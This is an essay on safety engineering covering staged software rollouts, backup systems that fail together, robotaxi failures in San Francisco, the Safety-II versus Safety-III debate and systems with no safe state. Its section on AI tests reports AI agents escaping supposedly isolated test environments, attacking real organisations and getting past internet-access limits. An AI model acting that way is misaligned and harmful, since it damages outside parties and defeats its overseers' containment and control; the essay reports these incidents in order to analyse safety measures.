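If a software update has a fault that harms one patient per 1,000 pump-days, and the company takes ten days to notice it and restore the old software, then updating all 100,000 pumps at once harms 100,000 × 0.001 × 10 = 1,000 patients. Updating only 500 pumps first limits the harm to five patients.

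The company doesn't know the harm rate beforehand, but it can choose how many pumps to update, and it can shorten the delay by phoning patients every day and keeping the old software ready to reinstall. Halving the delay halves the harm, whatever the fault is. Updating only 500 pumps means that no more than 500 patients can be injured, even if the harm rate is very high.

Ten days without harm would give the company 5,000 clean pump-days. By the rule of three, the harm rate is then probably below 3 in 5,000 per pump-day. That is still too weak a result to justify updating every pump, because a fault at that rate would harm 600 people in ten days. If the company wants to risk no more than six injuries in any stage, it can increase the number of pumps to 1,000, and then triple it after each clean stage:

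| Stage | Pumps with the new software | Clean pump-days beforehand | Upper bound on the harm rate per pump-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0 | Unknown |
| 2 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 1,667 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 4 | 9,000 | 45,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 5 | 27,000 | 135,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 6 | 81,000 | 405,000 | 1 in 135,000 |
| 7 | 100,000 | 1,215,000 | 1 in 405,000 |

Every pump would have the update after 60 days. The calculation assumes that the first patients resemble the rest and that any harm appears within ten days. Releasing the update in stages would not help with a fault that occurs only on 29 February. Such a fault could pass every stage and then affect all 100,000 pumps on the same day.

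The company also has to hear about the injuries. At one injury per 1,000 pump-days, the first 500 pumps would injure someone every two days on average. If patients report only one injury in five, the first report takes ten days on average instead of two. Managers can make underreporting worse by rewarding groups for having the fewest accidents and incidents. Leveson describes schemes like this in which staff reported fewer incidents. Serious accidents increased because nobody investigated the minor incidents that staff had hidden.

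### Backups that fail together

On 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, the computer that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control shut itself down. It had received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that passed Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code, DVL, as Deauville in France. The software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before it entered. It treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself so that controllers wouldn't get false information. NATS, which runs UK air traffic control, found in its own investigation that the system had acted as it should.

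A backup took over, received the same flight plan and shut down too. This took about 20 seconds, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software. The backup was mainly meant to protect against hardware failures, and no hardware had failed.

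Staff then entered flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800. NATS had to restrict flights, which affected more than 700,000 people and cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million. But the fallback worked as a way to prevent collisions, and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure.

Engineers had foreseen duplicate codes, and the design document required the software to handle them, but the manufacturer left out the necessary logic. The manufacturer later agreed that the design should have kept the backup from receiving a plan that had already stopped the main system. Each time engineers reconnected the system, the same plan was still in the queue and shut it down again. The manufacturer estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes of being asked, but NATS took more than four hours to ask.

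NATS estimated that a bigger margin, replacing 80% of the system's capacity with manual work, would take about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year. The review panel accepted that this was not justified, although the staff would pay for themselves if they prevented one failure this expensive every seven to nine years. NATS also expected that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors.

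Other backups have failed together for simpler reasons. Dulac and colleagues describe a three-engined airliner that lost oil pressure in every engine on a flight from Miami in the 1980s because mechanics had left the same small seals out of all three. They also note that the space shuttle *Challenger* had a second rubber seal behind the one that failed in the cold. Managers were more willing to launch because they trusted the second seal, but it failed too. Duplicate parts protect against random failures, but much less against a mistake or condition that affects all of them.

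One safety measure can also disable another. On the Boeing 787, one unit was supposed to blow smoke out of the aircraft if a battery overheated. When battery voltage fell, another unit shut down some electronics, including the ventilation. An overheating battery could trigger both responses, and in 2013 the smoke could not escape. According to Leveson, the software had met all its requirements.

### When stopping is dangerous

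Machines often respond to trouble by stopping, either immediately or after moving out of the way. Two driverless taxi companies in San Francisco had problems because their cars used the wrong response.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. The car should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit and the company eventually stopped operating, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

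Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of the city. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced this check as a precaution. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that they had to wait for replies, and some blocked traffic.

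CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* mentions 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections, under 1% of the crossings, though some cases may have gone unreported. But the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer.

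Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for its whole fleet. That may be enough if cars need help one at a time, but if 400 cars ask at once and each request takes two minutes to answer, the last car waits over 11 minutes. (The 400 and the two minutes are invented, but Waymo told the state regulator that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area that day.) CBS News also blames the loss of mobile phone service, which Waymo doesn't mention in its account. On either explanation, the power cut made the cars need help and also made help harder to get, which breaks the condition in the lifeboat argument.

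The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has argued for a stricter definition of the safe state that a driverless car must reach when it can't continue. He doubts that a car should count as fully able to operate on its own if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. The two San Francisco cases also show why such a definition is hard to meet. Whether a car should stop or move depends on what is around it, so it needs an accurate model of its surroundings just when something has gone wrong.

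ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a power cut, so that cars can cross dark junctions without asking remote staff. This fixes only one cause of gridlock. Waymo's cars were involved in gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations, and Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, describes jams in November after several cars could not get through flooded streets. A more general measure would be to limit the number of cars in an area to the number that remote staff could help at once. This would work for floods, parades and earthquakes, but Waymo could then serve fewer customers on ordinary days.

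### AI tests that were not isolated

When AI developers test what their models can do, they try to contain risky tests by running them in environments that they believe have no connection to real systems. In 2026 this belief proved false several times. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

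Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of hacking skills and some of its riskier training. Even when nobody can predict the next failure, a pause reduces the number of agents that could cause harm and gives engineers time to repair the containment.

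But the pauses came after the attacks. OpenAI says it did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The first pause did not prevent another failure. The Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent in training got past limits on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work with its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of a new model that, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Holding back a release means that no copies are in public use, but it doesn't protect outsiders from tests inside the company, and one company's pause doesn't restrict its competitors.

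### Should organisations rely on people to adapt?

Unexpected events often end well because somebody improvises. The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel bases an approach called Safety-II on this observation. He says the usual approach, which he calls Safety-I, aims for as few things as possible to go wrong, while Safety-II aims for as many as possible to go right. In *Resilient health care*, Braithwaite, Wears and Hollnagel observe that clinicians constantly adjust their work to conditions and succeed much more often than they fail. They want hospitals to support this ability as well as looking for errors.

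Leveson calls her alternative Safety-III. It keeps the aims of system safety and uses newer methods such as STPA. She objects that "going right" is too vague to guide anyone. For example, a chemical plant that releases poison while meeting its daily quota has still had something go right.

She also thinks people learn little about danger from success. She describes a real case in which a nurse had never given a certain drug before one type of operation, and this had never mattered. The hospital then introduced a procedure that required the drug. Nobody told the nurse, and everyone thought somebody else was giving it. A study of the earlier operations would have found nothing wrong with what the nurse did.

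Leveson wants people to adapt. She defines resilience as the whole system's ability to maintain its safety constraints when something unexpected happens, and argues that designers have to make this possible. For example, hospitals have emergency generators because even resourceful staff can do little without power.

The UK air traffic failure supports both sides. Staff picked out individual flights that could safely take off despite the restrictions, as Hollnagel would expect. But the main control centre had only seven terminals for entering flight plans by hand, so even the most skilled staff could not have restored normal traffic. NATS's investigators recommended procedures that would help in a wide range of events, not only a repeat of this one.

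The two approaches also depend on each other more than Leveson acknowledges. Analysts who want to know how nurses handle sepsis alerts in practice have to study ordinary shifts, most of which go well. Leveson is more convincing about what to do with the findings. If nurses regularly compensate for a badly designed alert, the hospital should fix it before a night when they are too busy to protect patients from its flaws. She also credits system safety with aviation's low accident rate, but she counts training, regulation and investigation as parts of system safety, so it is hard to tell which of them lowered the rate.

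### When there is no lifeboat

Some systems have no safe state to fall back on, or can do irreversible harm. Releasing them in stages may not help. If a single unit can cause a catastrophe, a first group of 500 is already too large. If a product can't be recalled, such as a living organism in the wild or an AI model whose files anyone can copy, the time to recall has no upper limit. Safety then depends on preventing the accident, and testing can't show that a very rare accident is rare enough.

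In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that people should not build some systems at all. He compared how catastrophic a system's accidents could be with how costly it would be to do without the system. He recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricting genetic engineering and some sea transport, and keeping but improving others, such as aviation and chemical plants.

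Dulac and colleagues reply that simpler and more loosely coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. They also accept that engineers can't decide how much risk is worth taking, because that is a moral and political question. Their reply argues against the claim that accidents in complex systems are inevitable, but Perrow's recommendation can stand without that claim. It requires only that nobody can rule the accident out, nothing would limit its effects, and the loss would be unbearable.

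Doing without a system has its own dangers. A country that closes its nuclear plants may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people every year even without an accident. Sometimes operators can keep a system and remove most of what could cause a catastrophe. The pesticide factory at Bhopal in India stored tens of tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical, and a leak in 1984 killed thousands of people. Some other manufacturers then began making the chemical only as they used it, so they had little of it on site that could leak.
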